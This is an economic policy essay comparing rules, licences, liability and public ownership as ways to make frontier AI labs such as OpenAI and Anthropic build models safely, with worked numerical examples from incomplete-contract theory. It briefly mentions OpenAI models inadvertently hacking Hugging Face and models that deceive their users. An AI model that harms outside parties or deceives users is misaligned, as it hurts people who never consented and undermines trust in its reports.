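# Regulating Private AI Developers or Owning Them: How Rules, Licences, Liability and Public Ownership Compare as Ways to Secure Safety

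## The two instruments and the terms needed to compare them

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies and public bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading labs in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are privately owned. Shareholders own them or their parent companies, and the managers who run them answer to those shareholders. A government that wants these labs to build models safely has two broad instruments. It can regulate them, constraining what they do while leaving them with their owners, or it can take them into public ownership and direct them itself. Economists have studied the same choice for prisons, utilities and defence, and most of the terms below come from their work.

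### One decision under three kinds of owner

Suppose a lab is testing a newly trained model before release and finds that it can do something possibly dangerous that no law, licence or contract mentions. Someone has to decide whether to release the model anyway, hold it back, retrain it, or stop the research that revealed the danger. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

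Something close to this happened in 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, as Anthropic (2026) disclosed on December 5 in a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies told the US government, consulted it on what to publish and when, restricted access to the findings and did not disclose their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, was more worried. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the labs to pause this line of work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the labs did so. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that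 slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from similar discoveries. The state and the labs may well have disagreed, and on this account the government requested a pause rather than ordering one.

Who has the final say depends on who owns the lab and what powers the law gives the regulator. In an unregulated private lab, the managers decide. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI said it would still release the model broadly soon, but would at first reserve the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers. By that account, the company both judged the danger and decided how to address it while preparing to sell its shares to the public.

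For a private lab under regulation, the answer depends on the wording of the law. If a statute lists forbidden capabilities and this one is not on the list, the managers decide, as they would without a regulator. If the statute gives an authority a general power to refuse a release, it can refuse this one for a reason nobody wrote down beforehand. That power alone would not let the authority move fifty engineers onto the problem or change the bonus scheme that made the managers hurry.

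A state that owned the lab could do all of these things through a minister or an agency head, without finding a clause that authorised the order. The order might not be safe, however, because the state may want the dangerous capability for itself. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

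### Ownership as the right to decide what nobody wrote down

This way of thinking about ownership goes back to Grossman and Hart (1986), *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, which starts from the premise that contracts are incomplete. It costs too much to foresee every situation and specify unambiguously what each party must do, so some situations arise that the contract does not cover. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, and new information then makes a second print run profitable. If the contract does not mention a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one. Grossman and Hart call the right to decide in such cases the residual right of control, and they more or less define ownership as holding it.

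Under their definition, the owner of a machine may use it in every way except those he has signed away and those that the government or someone else has taken from him by force. On this reading, regulation takes particular rights from a lab's shareholders and leaves them the rest, since a statute, like a contract, cannot cover every case. Nationalization takes the remaining rights too.

Their formal model has two dates. At the first, two managers sign a contract, and each then invests effort that the other can observe but neither could prove to a court. Economists call such effort "not verifiable". At the second date, the managers face decisions that were too complicated to write into the contract. The owner of each asset makes the decisions about it unless the two managers negotiate a different outcome. Because bargaining costs nothing in the model and both managers have the same information,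 they always reach the efficient decision. Ownership changes who gains most from the bargain, and therefore how hard each manager works at the first date.

A government that wants a private AI lab to pause can still plead with it, pay it or threaten it, but the lab may refuse or demand payment. The result that bargaining leads to the right decision assumes that both parties have the same information, which a state and a lab seldom do. If the government owns the lab instead, the lab's manager has less reason to invest because they may lose control at any moment. The government cannot promise to intervene only when it would help, since residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could specify in advance.

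Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, two French economists of regulation, added a distinction between two kinds of control the state can hold over a firm. External control covers the firm's dealings with outsiders, including the quality of its product, its price and, for an AI lab, the release of a model. Internal control covers decisions inside the firm about inputs, investment, staff and managers' pay. Firms fall into three types, depending on who holds each kind of control.

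| Type of firm | External control | Internal control | Who decides on a danger no rule foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public enterprise | State | State | The state, on every aspect |
| Private regulated firm | State | Shareholders | The regulator as far as its powers reach, managers on the rest |
| Private unregulated firm | Shareholders | Shareholders | Managers |

The boundary is less clear for AI than for electricity. A power station harms outsiders mostly through what leaves the plant, whereas a lab can use a model in its own research long before any customer sees it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that one of Amodei's proposals is a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. This rule would govern an input to research, so by the definition above it would reach into internal control, even though the shareholders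 would still own the lab.

### Why a private developer may spend too little on safety

All of this matters mainly if labs lack sufficient reason of their own to be careful. An old argument that they do lack it concerns externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Hugging Face had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran its models, and OpenAI later conceded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

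Let *s* be what a lab spends on safety, *p(s)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *s* rises, and *H* the total harm an accident would do. If the lab would bear only a share λ of that harm, it picks *s* to minimise *s* + *p(s)*λ*H*, while society would want it to minimise *s* + *p(s)H*. The lab stops spending once another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. If λ is one tenth, it stops when the last dollar spent still reduces total expected harm by ten dollars.

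Competition makes this worse, because a careful lab loses customers and investors to a faster one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Downes (2026), in a commentary on that piece, reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Labs do sometimes hold back. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. A reputation for safety is worth money, and managers have consciences. The externality argument holds as long as these motives are weaker than the full harm would justify, which seems hard to deny when that harm could exceed what the company is worth.

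This argument supports state action, but not any particular kind. A state that owned every American lab could end the race among them, but not the race with labs abroad, and its officials would give *H* only as much weight as political pressure forced them to.

### Rules, licences and liability

Regulation takes three main forms, and they act on the lab's calculation in different places.

Rules are duties that the state sets in advance and enforces with penalties, such as running certain tests, reporting certain incidents, and guarding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) against theft. They try to fix parts of *s* directly, but they can only require what their drafters thought of. The list that Amodei put to Congress in November 2026 consists largely of rules, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access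 inside a lab comparable to that of its staff).

Licensing bans an activity, such as training or releasing a model above some level of capability, until an authority approves it. The lab has to persuade the authority and can no longer go ahead just because no rule forbids its plans. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block training or releases, and Washington came close to using such a power in June 2026, when it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5. In Grossman and Hart's terms, a licence that the authority has real discretion to refuse gives the state the residual right over one decision and leaves the rest with the owner.

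Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It raises λ, ideally to one, and leaves the lab's managers to work out the cheapest precautions themselves. In principle it can cover unforeseen dangers, because nobody has to describe a danger until it has hurt someone. Its limitations are that someone must get hurt first and that the lab must then be able to pay.

Ownership replaces the person doing the calculation.

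### Who wants which instrument in 2026

The heads of the big labs are asking for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei had each published a plan by July. The three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. Their best argument is that voluntary restraint binds only the labs that choose it, so a lab willing to slow down needs a law to slow its rivals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that regulation is bent to serve the firms it covers, because large labs can absorb fixed compliance costs that startups cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race for market share is likely to lead to the worst outcomes,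 but points out that Amodei's company is winning that race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

Public management has its most worked-out defence in Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. OpenAI and Anthropic, they argue, were each the work of people who feared what corporations would do with AI, and market incentives turned both into the kind of corporation their founders had feared. If good intentions gave way twice, the fault lies in the form of ownership. They would run the research side like the national laboratories and the computing side like a water or power utility, and would ration training runs by public cost and benefit. The proposal is conditional on the companies failing in the financial markets. It is also less about catastrophe than about whom the labs serve, since the two regard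 artificial general intelligence as a fanciful goal. (In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) they had preferred a different remedy to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake.)

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues against waiting for a crash to nationalize, and likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. His strongest point is that the public cannot see inside the labs, so when people there talk of a real chance of human extinction, it cannot tell a sincere warning from a sales pitch. He is less fair to a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. He reads the threshold as permission to do anything smaller, but a threshold for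 blocking a release does not make lesser harm lawful. It does illustrate that a rule has to set its limits before anyone knows the cases it will apply to.

Adam Thierer opposes all of this in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He treats markets as a process of discovery, in which rival firms learn by trying which designs work because nobody knows in advance. Under state control, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to build, without the knowledge to do so. He prefers broad taxes or generally applicable regulation. His argument is mainly about innovation, but it also bears on safety, since the methods that make models safe have to be discovered too.

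Thierer rejects both hard nationalization and "soft" nationalization, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing. Others use "soft nationalization" for a forecast in which the state gradually acquires control while shareholders keep their shares. On this view, authority over the release of models matters more than ownership of the company. The Cairo Review describes three steps: visibility through reporting and model evaluations, then conditional permission for training runs and releases, then operational integration, with classified development and government priority over computing capacity. Seizure would follow only if these steps failed, or after a crisis. The best argument for expecting this path is that procurement, export controls and security classification already give the US government much of what it wants, whereas a takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual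 property and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly.

VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This gives the forecast some support, though he gives no source. The forecast's weakness is its assumption that legal and financial obstacles will keep deterring a government however frightened it becomes. A state that seriously expected to lose control of AI might find ways round those obstacles.

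Much of this debate is about power, wealth and growth, on which the economics of incomplete contracts has little to offer. It can help identify which safety duties the state can secure from a private owner and which it can secure only by being the owner. If officials can describe a duty in advance, check it from outside and enforce it in court, that duty is a poor reason to nationalize a developer. The case for ownership has to rest on the duties that fail at least one of those tests, and on the state being better placed than the current owners to make the decisions that rules and contracts leave open.

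## The conditions under which regulation and ownership give the same result

If officials could describe, check and enforce every safety duty, ownership of the labs would not affect safety. Economists have reached this conclusion by arguing both that a state-owned firm can always do at least as well as a private one and that a private firm can always do at least as well as a state-owned one. If both arguments are right, the two forms do equally well. Schmidt (1995), in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, points out that both arguments require a government to be rational and well organised, but not benevolent. A government that cared more about cyberweapons than about safety would also get what it wanted under either arrangement.

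### How a state firm could copy a private one

The first argument began as a question about companies. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1985) asked why one giant firm does not produce everything. He imagined a large firm that buys a supplier, leaves it to run exactly as before, and steps in only where coordination brings a net gain, a policy he called selective intervention. The combined firm can then never do worse than the two separate firms, and will sometimes do better. The same reasoning would apply to each further purchase, until one firm owned the whole economy.

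Schmidt applies the same reasoning to the state. On this argument, nationalization can only help, because a government that bought a lab could keep its managers, bonus scheme and release schedule, and overrule the managers only when a launch looked likely to hurt outsiders.

Williamson posed the puzzle in order to find out where the reasoning breaks down. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, lists four promises that the policy needs:

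- The new owner lets the acquired firm keep its net earnings, so that its managers try as hard as before.
- Those managers take due care of assets that now belong to someone else.
- The owner intervenes only when it expects a net gain.
- The owner reports the gains honestly and shares them as agreed.

None of these promises is self-enforcing. A manager who earns the profit but no longer owns the machines has reason to run them hard and leave the maintenance to a successor. The owner controls the accounts, and can shrink the manager's profit by changing internal prices or charging more costs to the division. In a nationalized lab, the director might neglect the security of the model weights, or long-term safety research that would produce results only under the next director. The ministry could wipe out the director's bonus by charging the lab more for computing. Monitoring would limit such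 behaviour but would cost money. Fixed salaries would remove much of the temptation but also reduce managers' motivation somewhat.

Williamson concluded that selective intervention is not feasible. Grossman and Hart agree because, as explained earlier, an owner cannot bind itself in advance over powers that nobody could specify. The economist Peter Klein notes in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?* (2010) that not everyone accepts Williamson's argument, and he prefers a different explanation of why firms stay limited in size. The strong profit incentives that a state would struggle to copy are also part of what makes AI labs hurry, so failing to reproduce them might not be a loss for safety.

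### How a private firm could match a state one

The second argument comes from Sappington and Stiglitz (1987), in *Privatization, Information and Incentives*. They assume a government with three aims: to have the most capable producer do the work efficiently, to benefit the people it thinks should benefit, and to leave the producer as little profit as possible. Their Fundamental Privatization Theorem gives conditions under which a three-step auction achieves all these aims, so that public production cannot improve on private production.

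1. The state sets a value V(Q) on every level of output Q, including any concern for how the benefits are distributed. It promises to pay the producer P(Q) = V(Q).
2. Two or more firms bid for the right to receive these payments. They are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about average profit, and they hold the same beliefs about what production will cost. The highest bidder wins.
3. Just before production, the winner learns its actual cost. It then chooses Q.

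The state pays the winner what its output is worth to the state, and the winner bears the full cost, so the quantity that maximises its profit also maximises the surplus. This is the quantity the state would have chosen had it known the cost. Competition in the second step pushes the winning bid up to the expected surplus, so the winner makes no profit on average. Cavaliere and Scabrosetti's *Privatization and Efficiency* (2006) traces the scheme to Loeb and Magat's *Decentralized method for utility regulation* (1979), which proposed letting utilities set their own prices and paying them a subsidy based on the benefit to consumers.

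An example with invented numbers shows how the mechanism works. Let *y* be the level of safety, which the state values at 10*y* − *y*²/2, and suppose each unit costs either 2 or 4, with equal chance. An extra unit is worth 10 − *y* to the state, so the winner adds units until 10 − *y* equals the unit cost, stopping at 8 if the cost is 2 and at 6 if it is 4.

| | Unit cost 2 | Unit cost 4 | Average |
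|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level the winner chooses | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Payment from the state | 48 | 42 | 45 |
| Cost to the winner | 16 | 24 | 20 |
| Surplus | 32 | 18 | 25 |
| Winner's profit after bidding 25 | 7 | −7 | 0 |

Risk-neutral firms bid 25, the average surplus, so the state captures all of it without learning the cost. On average, the state pays out 45 and recovers 25. Its net spending of 20 equals what it would have spent on costs if it had owned the lab, known the cost and chosen the best safety level each time. Under a uniform rule, the state would have to fix one safety level in advance. Its best choice would be 7, which gives a slightly lower average surplus of 24.5.

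Charging the lab works just as well as paying it to be safe. In this example, safety is worth at most 50, at *y* = 10. If the state charged the lab for the shortfall, 50 − V(*y*), the lab would face the same trade-off and choose 8 or 6 as before. This is the earlier formula with λ equal to one, where the lab bears all the harm it might cause.

The scheme can fail when costs are high, as the high-cost column shows. If the winner paid its 25 in cash beforehand, it cannot recover the money, so it still does best to supply 6 units. If instead it owes the state the 25 and can go bankrupt, it will walk away rather than lose 7, and the state gets no safety. Firms that foresee this will bid up to 32, because they expect to pay only when costs are low. The state then gains 32 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 16 instead of the 25 it expected.

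Sappington and Stiglitz knew of no major case in which a government had used the procedure, but they treat ordinary regulation as loosely similar to it. In many regulated industries, nobody auctions the right to produce, and the regulator seldom pays the firm the full social value of its output. Instead, the regulator restricts prices, returns and admissible costs, and changes the terms from time to time. Amodei's proposals for the labs are just as far from the ideal contract, because none of the assessments, audits and vetoes he proposes rewards a lab for being safer than the rules require.

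### Checking the conditions against frontier AI

Sappington and Stiglitz meant the theorem to serve as a checklist, since private production may fall short of the state's goals if any one of the conditions fails.

Frontier labs probably disagree about what safety will cost, because each keeps some of its methods secret and learns mostly from its own training runs. Suppose that in the example one lab is convinced the unit cost will be 2. It can afford to bid up to 32, while its rivals bid 25, so the contract goes to the lab that is most optimistic about the cost of safety. This is tolerable if the winner cannot escape its losses, because it will still choose the right level of safety once it learns the true cost, but it is dangerous if the winner can escape them.

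The state may also know things that the labs do not, for example about foreign attempts to steal their work. Sappington and Stiglitz suggest that when such knowledge is hard to pass on except by working closely with the producer, the best arrangement may be whichever makes close cooperation easiest. They leave open how often this matters.

Attitudes to risk could also distort the auction. A firm that disliked the gamble between gaining 7 and losing 7 would bid less than 25, so the contract might go to the firm most willing to take risks, even if another could produce more cheaply. Cavaliere and Scabrosetti think this kind of failure could help explain why states got involved in early electrification, railways and the European aircraft industry, which required new technology and huge investments. It is a weaker reason for states to own AI labs as long as private investors are willing to carry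 the risk.

The number of bidders depends on what the state auctions. A handful of American labs could compete for a right to train frontier models. Once a lab has trained a model, though, a rival could hardly bid to make that model safe without first obtaining its weights. A lone bidder would offer almost nothing and keep nearly the whole surplus of 25. It would still choose a safety level of 8 or 6, so the immediate loss is to the state's budget. Some safety may also be lost, because a state with few bidders can usually raise its revenue by deliberately distorting output a little, as Sappington and Stiglitz point out. When they wrote, American oil and gas tracts had recently drawn fewer than two bidders each on average.

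AI labs plainly do not meet the condition of unlimited liability, because the losses from a catastrophe caused by AI could exceed everything a lab owns. Sappington and Stiglitz give the example of national defence, where the losses from failure could far exceed any bond that a private producer could post.

The state must also keep to the agreed terms, neither taxing away the winner's profit if costs turn out low nor rescuing the winner if they turn out high. Frontier labs have good reason to doubt that it will. Sanders has already proposed that the public take a 50% stake, and in June 2026 Washington restricted access to a model that Anthropic had built under the existing rules. The restriction may have been wise, but a lab that expects the terms to change will base its investment on the reward it expects to receive, not on the announced V.

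The remaining conditions concern what officials can put into the contract, and when these fail the state loses safety as well as money. First, the state has to know V. Nobody in the American debate could write this function down. Amodei worries about losing control of a model, while Schneier and Sanders regard artificial general intelligence as fanciful, and the two views imply very different prices for the same precaution. The state is also several bodies, including Congress, the regulators and the intelligence agencies. If each controls part of a lab's reward, the parts may not add up to a consistent V. Sappington and Stiglitz see a possible case for public provision where people are unsure what they want and the product keeps changing, as in education, because the government may need to supervise continually and public provision makes that easier.

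Someone also has to measure *y*. Officials can count the tests that a model passes and the incidents that a lab reports, but they want to pay for a low probability of a rare disaster, and a few years without a disaster are weak evidence of that. Even if the chance of a disaster were one in twenty each year, there would be about an 86% chance of three years without one. If the contract pays for test results instead, it will mostly produce better test results rather than a lower risk of disaster.

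A licence that other firms can bid for can partly solve this problem when the parties can see quality but not prove it to a court. Neeman and Orosel (2004), in *Contestable Licensing*, model a firm that holds an exclusive licence only until another firm offers to pay more for it. They find that this threat, combined with regulatory oversight, can produce efficient outcomes. It would help with a lab whose carelessness was visible to experts, but not much with a danger that the experts had missed.

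Safety also involves more than one product. Sappington and Stiglitz observe that a company cannot make military equipment without learning military secrets, so a state that wants to control the secrets may have to compromise on who makes the equipment. A similar difficulty arises with AI labs, since Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

Finally, the contract has to cover every contingency, including dangers nobody has imagined yet. Sappington and Stiglitz thought this virtually impossible where technology is complex and changes often, as in defence. It is at least as hard for frontier AI.

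### Why secrecy alone does not settle the matter

Ackerman's strongest argument for nationalization was that the public cannot see inside the labs. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, explains why this is not enough by itself to justify nationalization. Much of the economics of privatization had assumed that the parties could write a complete contract and that the only problems were hidden information and hidden effort. Under those assumptions, an owner has no special power, because the initial contract already settles everything that anyone could specify. Ownership matters only when the contract leaves gaps for the owner to fill.

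A lab's director may know how dangerous a new model is and prefer not to say. A regulator then has to give the director a reason to be candid, perhaps by promising leniency to labs that report problems early. If the state buys the lab and keeps the director, the minister knows no more than the regulator did and has to offer the same kind of reason. In *Comment on "Public versus Regulated Private Enterprise," by Willig*, Laffont (1994) makes the general point that any flaw in the way a government manages a public firm reappears in the way it regulates a private one.

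The minister might well know more as an owner, though, because an owner can inspect the firm directly. Schmidt argues that inside information comes with ownership and that an owner cannot simply transfer it to an outsider, since whoever owns the firm controls its accounting system and can shape what the accounts show. Grossman and Hart assumed the opposite, that anyone who can audit a subsidiary could also audit a separate company, but conceded in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes belong to the owner alone. An owner's better access is still consistent with Hart's logic, because a right of access that no contract can transfer is a gap in the contract. But secrecy can then be a reason for ownership, if no law can give an outsider the same view. Laffont doubts that owners do see more, recalling that the French finance ministry claimed to know less about certain firms after their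 nationalization, because their directors could now bypass it and go directly to the president.

### What a failed condition does not prove

Most of the conditions fail for frontier AI, but that does not show that the state should own the labs. Sappington and Stiglitz warn against this kind of inference. Their theorem identifies where private production may fall short of an ideal. It is harder to tell whether public production would come any closer, because that requires a theory of how governments behave, which they did not claim to have. In *An Agency Perspective on the Costs and Benefits of Privatization*, Martimort (2006) takes the analysis further and finds that gaps in contracts can favour either form of ownership, depending on the gap.

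Each failed condition therefore raises the question of whether a change of owner would repair it. Under public ownership, ministers would still not know what safety is worth or have an instrument for measuring it. The penalties that a state can impose on its own officials are limited too, as Sappington and Stiglitz note, and a single national lab would leave no other lab to compare it with. Ownership helps most when something unforeseen happens, because the state can give an order at once without reopening a contract. Sappington and Stiglitz think public provision is more likely to be the better choice for tasks that are new and complex, and where quick adaptation is crucial. They add that the same ease of intervention makes abuse harder to control.

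Williamson proposes a similar test, which he calls remediableness. A critic of an existing arrangement has to describe a better one that is feasible and count the cost of getting there. Under this test, the alternative to a badly regulated private lab is a nationalized lab run by real ministers, who would still be arguing about V.

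## Safety rules and what they leave unspecified

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) remark in a footnote to *The Proper Scope of Government* that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, and vice versa. Their paper is mainly about prisons. A government can run a prison itself or hire a company to run it, but no contract with the company will cover every way of saving money on guards. The paper compares what a private owner and a public manager would do about matters the contract leaves out. With a small addition, the model can also be used to work out how good a rule must be to make public ownership unnecessary.

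### Cutting costs and improving quality

In the model, one manager runs a facility and has agreed with the government to supply a basic service at a fixed price. The manager can then put effort *e* into finding ways to cut costs and effort *i* into finding ways to improve quality. The benefit to society, B, and the manager's costs, C, become:

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money that cost-cutting saves, b(e) is the quality it destroys, and β(i) is the value of the improvements minus the cost of providing them. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. In an AI lab, a cost cut might be a shorter round of tests before release, and an improvement might be a better method for catching a model that deceives its users. The agreement is too vague to cover either, so neither breaches it. Both parties can observe the efforts and their effects, but they can't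 prove them to a court.

Society does best when the last unit of each kind of effort returns exactly what it costs. This means c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where c′ is the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and b′ and β′ are the corresponding changes in b and β.

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval and keeps the whole saving, so it keeps cutting until c′(e) = 1. This condition leaves out the damage the cuts do, which is why private owners cut too much. An improvement earns the owner nothing until the government agrees to pay for it, and the model assumes that the two split the gain equally. The owner therefore stops at ½β′(i) = 1 and improves quality less than would be best for society.

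A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, so the two bargain over the gain net of any damage. The conditions become (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1. In this model λ is the share of a new idea's value that the government would lose if it replaced the manager, not the share of harm it stood for earlier. An easily replaced manager has a low λ and little reason to look for new ideas. Even an irreplaceable manager (λ = 1) receives only half of an idea's value. Public managers therefore innovate too little, but they also make few harmful cuts.

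Private provision is always cheaper in this model, but its quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues find that private ownership is clearly better when cost cuts do little damage. State ownership is clearly better when the damage nearly cancels the saving and either improvements matter little or public employees have about as much reason to make them as private ones do. In AI safety, the damage may well be that large. But improvements matter, since people are still inventing the methods that make models safe, so the case for state ownership depends mainly on whether public researchers have about as much reason to make improvements as private ones do.

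### How much of the damage a rule has to reach

An example with invented numbers shows how a rule changes the comparison. Let c = 4√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5. Each unit of money saved does θ units of damage, so b = θc. The surplus is the saving minus the damage, plus the improvements, minus the cost of both efforts.

- A private owner under no rule sets 2/√e = 1, so *e* is 4 and the saving is 8. Setting ½ × 2/√i = 1 gives an *i* of 1 and improvements worth 4. The surplus is 8 − 8θ + 4 − 5, or 7 − 8θ.
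- A public manager sets ¼(1 − θ) × 2/√e = 1, so √e is (1 − θ)/2 and the saving is 2(1 − θ). Setting ¼ × 2/√i = 1 gives an *i* of 0.25 and improvements worth 2. The surplus is 1.75(1 − θ)² + 1.75.

State and private ownership produce the same surplus when θ is about 0.63, and state ownership produces more above that. At θ = 0.75, the surplus is 1.86 under state ownership and 1 under private ownership.

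If a rule makes the private owner pay for a share *k* of the damage, the owner's condition becomes c′(e) − kb′(e) = 1, so √e = 2(1 − kθ). When *k* is one half, √e falls from 2 to 1.25, the saving falls to 5 and the damage falls from 6 to 3.75. The payment only moves money from the firm to the state, so it does not enter the surplus.

| At θ = 0.75 | Saving | Damage | Improvements | Cost of effort | Surplus |
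|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private owner, no rule | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Private owner charged for half the damage | 5 | 3.75 | 4 | 2.56 | 2.69 |
| State ownership | 0.5 | 0.375 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.86 |
| Ideal | 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

A rule that covers half the damage works much better than public ownership, and one that covers about 21% works equally well. Even a weak rule helps this much because the last cuts an unregulated owner makes are barely worth the effort of finding them, so a small charge is enough to make the owner drop them.

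This result depends on counting money saved as well as safety, and a government worried about catastrophe may not care much about the money. If only safety counts, measured as improvements minus damage, the state-owned lab gains 1.63 and the private lab under the half-strength rule gains 0.25. The rule would have to reach about 81% of the damage to match the state-owned lab on safety.

The example also spreads the charge evenly over every shortcut, whereas real rules cover some shortcuts and miss others. If the rules cover each shortcut either fully or not at all, the owner nearly gives up the covered ones and pursues the rest as hard as before. The rules must then cover about 38% of shortcuts to match public ownership. They would have to cover still more if the firm moved its effort from the covered shortcuts to the others, which this version of the model does not allow.

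The choice of λ matters even more. If λ were 1, state ownership would yield 3.19, and a rule that charges evenly for damage would have to reach about 83% of that damage to do as well. Good AI researchers are hard to replace, so a national lab might have a higher λ than a prison.

### Where the model fits AI badly

In a prison contract the state is the only buyer, and the private owner in the table makes improvements worth 4 because the government will pay half their value. An AI lab sells to millions of customers, who will pay for fewer mistakes in their own work but very little for a lower risk of harm to strangers. Hart and colleagues show that competition can give private suppliers exactly the right incentives when buyers judge quality for themselves, but this does not protect people who are not buyers.

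If nobody pays for the safety of outsiders, the owner in the example has no reason to improve it, and every private surplus falls by 3. The half-strength rule then yields −0.31, and a rule that charged for all the damage would yield only 0.25, compared with 1.86 under state ownership. So rules do well in this example only if the state rewards improvements as well as punishing cuts, which Amodei's proposals would not do. Labs have some other reasons to study safety, so the true figure presumably lies between these extremes.

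The model also assumes that both sides observe quality. Officials outside a lab often do not know what it has cut, so they cannot charge the lab for the damage or bargain over it.

Finally, the main analysis assumes that the damage from a cut never exceeds the saving. That assumption is plainly wrong for a catastrophe, since skipping a cheap test could expose the public to an enormous expected loss. Hart and colleagues set this case aside but note that it is easy to analyse. Suppose θ is 1.5. A private owner who finds a shortcut has the right to use it, so the government pays the owner not to. If they split the gain equally, the owner receives half the sum of the saving and the damage, so a more dangerous shortcut earns a larger payment. In the example, the owner puts 6.25 units of effort into finding shortcuts that nobody will use, and the surplus is −3.25. Under public ownership, the government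 refuses to allow the shortcut, the manager does not look for one, and the surplus is 1.75. A ban would also work if someone anticipated the shortcut.

### Three ways to write a safety rule

A rule can prescribe measures, such as a particular test, a way of storing the weights, or Amodei's proposed pause before a lab uses a new model in its own research. In the contract model's terms, the state moves an item from the gaps in the contract into the basic service. Officials can usually check whether the lab has complied. But the lab remains free to economise on everything else, and it must keep carrying out the measure even after the measure stops being useful.

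An outcome rule sets a required result, such as a maximum rate at which a model helps testers build a weapon, and lets the lab choose how to reach it. This suits a field where methods change every few months, and it rewards a lab for finding cheaper methods. But as described earlier, officials can measure test results but can hardly measure the risk of a rare disaster, so a lab can comply without becoming much safer.

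Legislators in 2025 and 2026 mostly chose instead to require labs to write a safety plan and follow it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on such published safety frameworks among state bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. In effect, each lab still decides what safety requires, but it must publish its plan and is bound by it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the best argument for letting labs write their own safety plans. The labs hold much of the technical expertise, and rules written too early could entrench bad practice. Letting labs design their own safeguards and publish the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims, produces the knowledge that later, stricter rules will need. A plan can also cover dangers that no legislator has heard of, because the people who write it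 work with the models every day. But a lab can write a plan that commits it to little, and how much that matters depends on what each law requires of the plan.

### The rules in California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first such law in the United States. New York followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can comply.

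| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Computing power that brings a model under the rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Safety plan | Compulsory and public | Compulsory and public | Through the Code |
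| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have a plan. The plan must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability levels that would signal a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not set any capability level, specify any test or define how much risk is too much. It does forbid a company from ignoring its own plan or making materially false statements about it.

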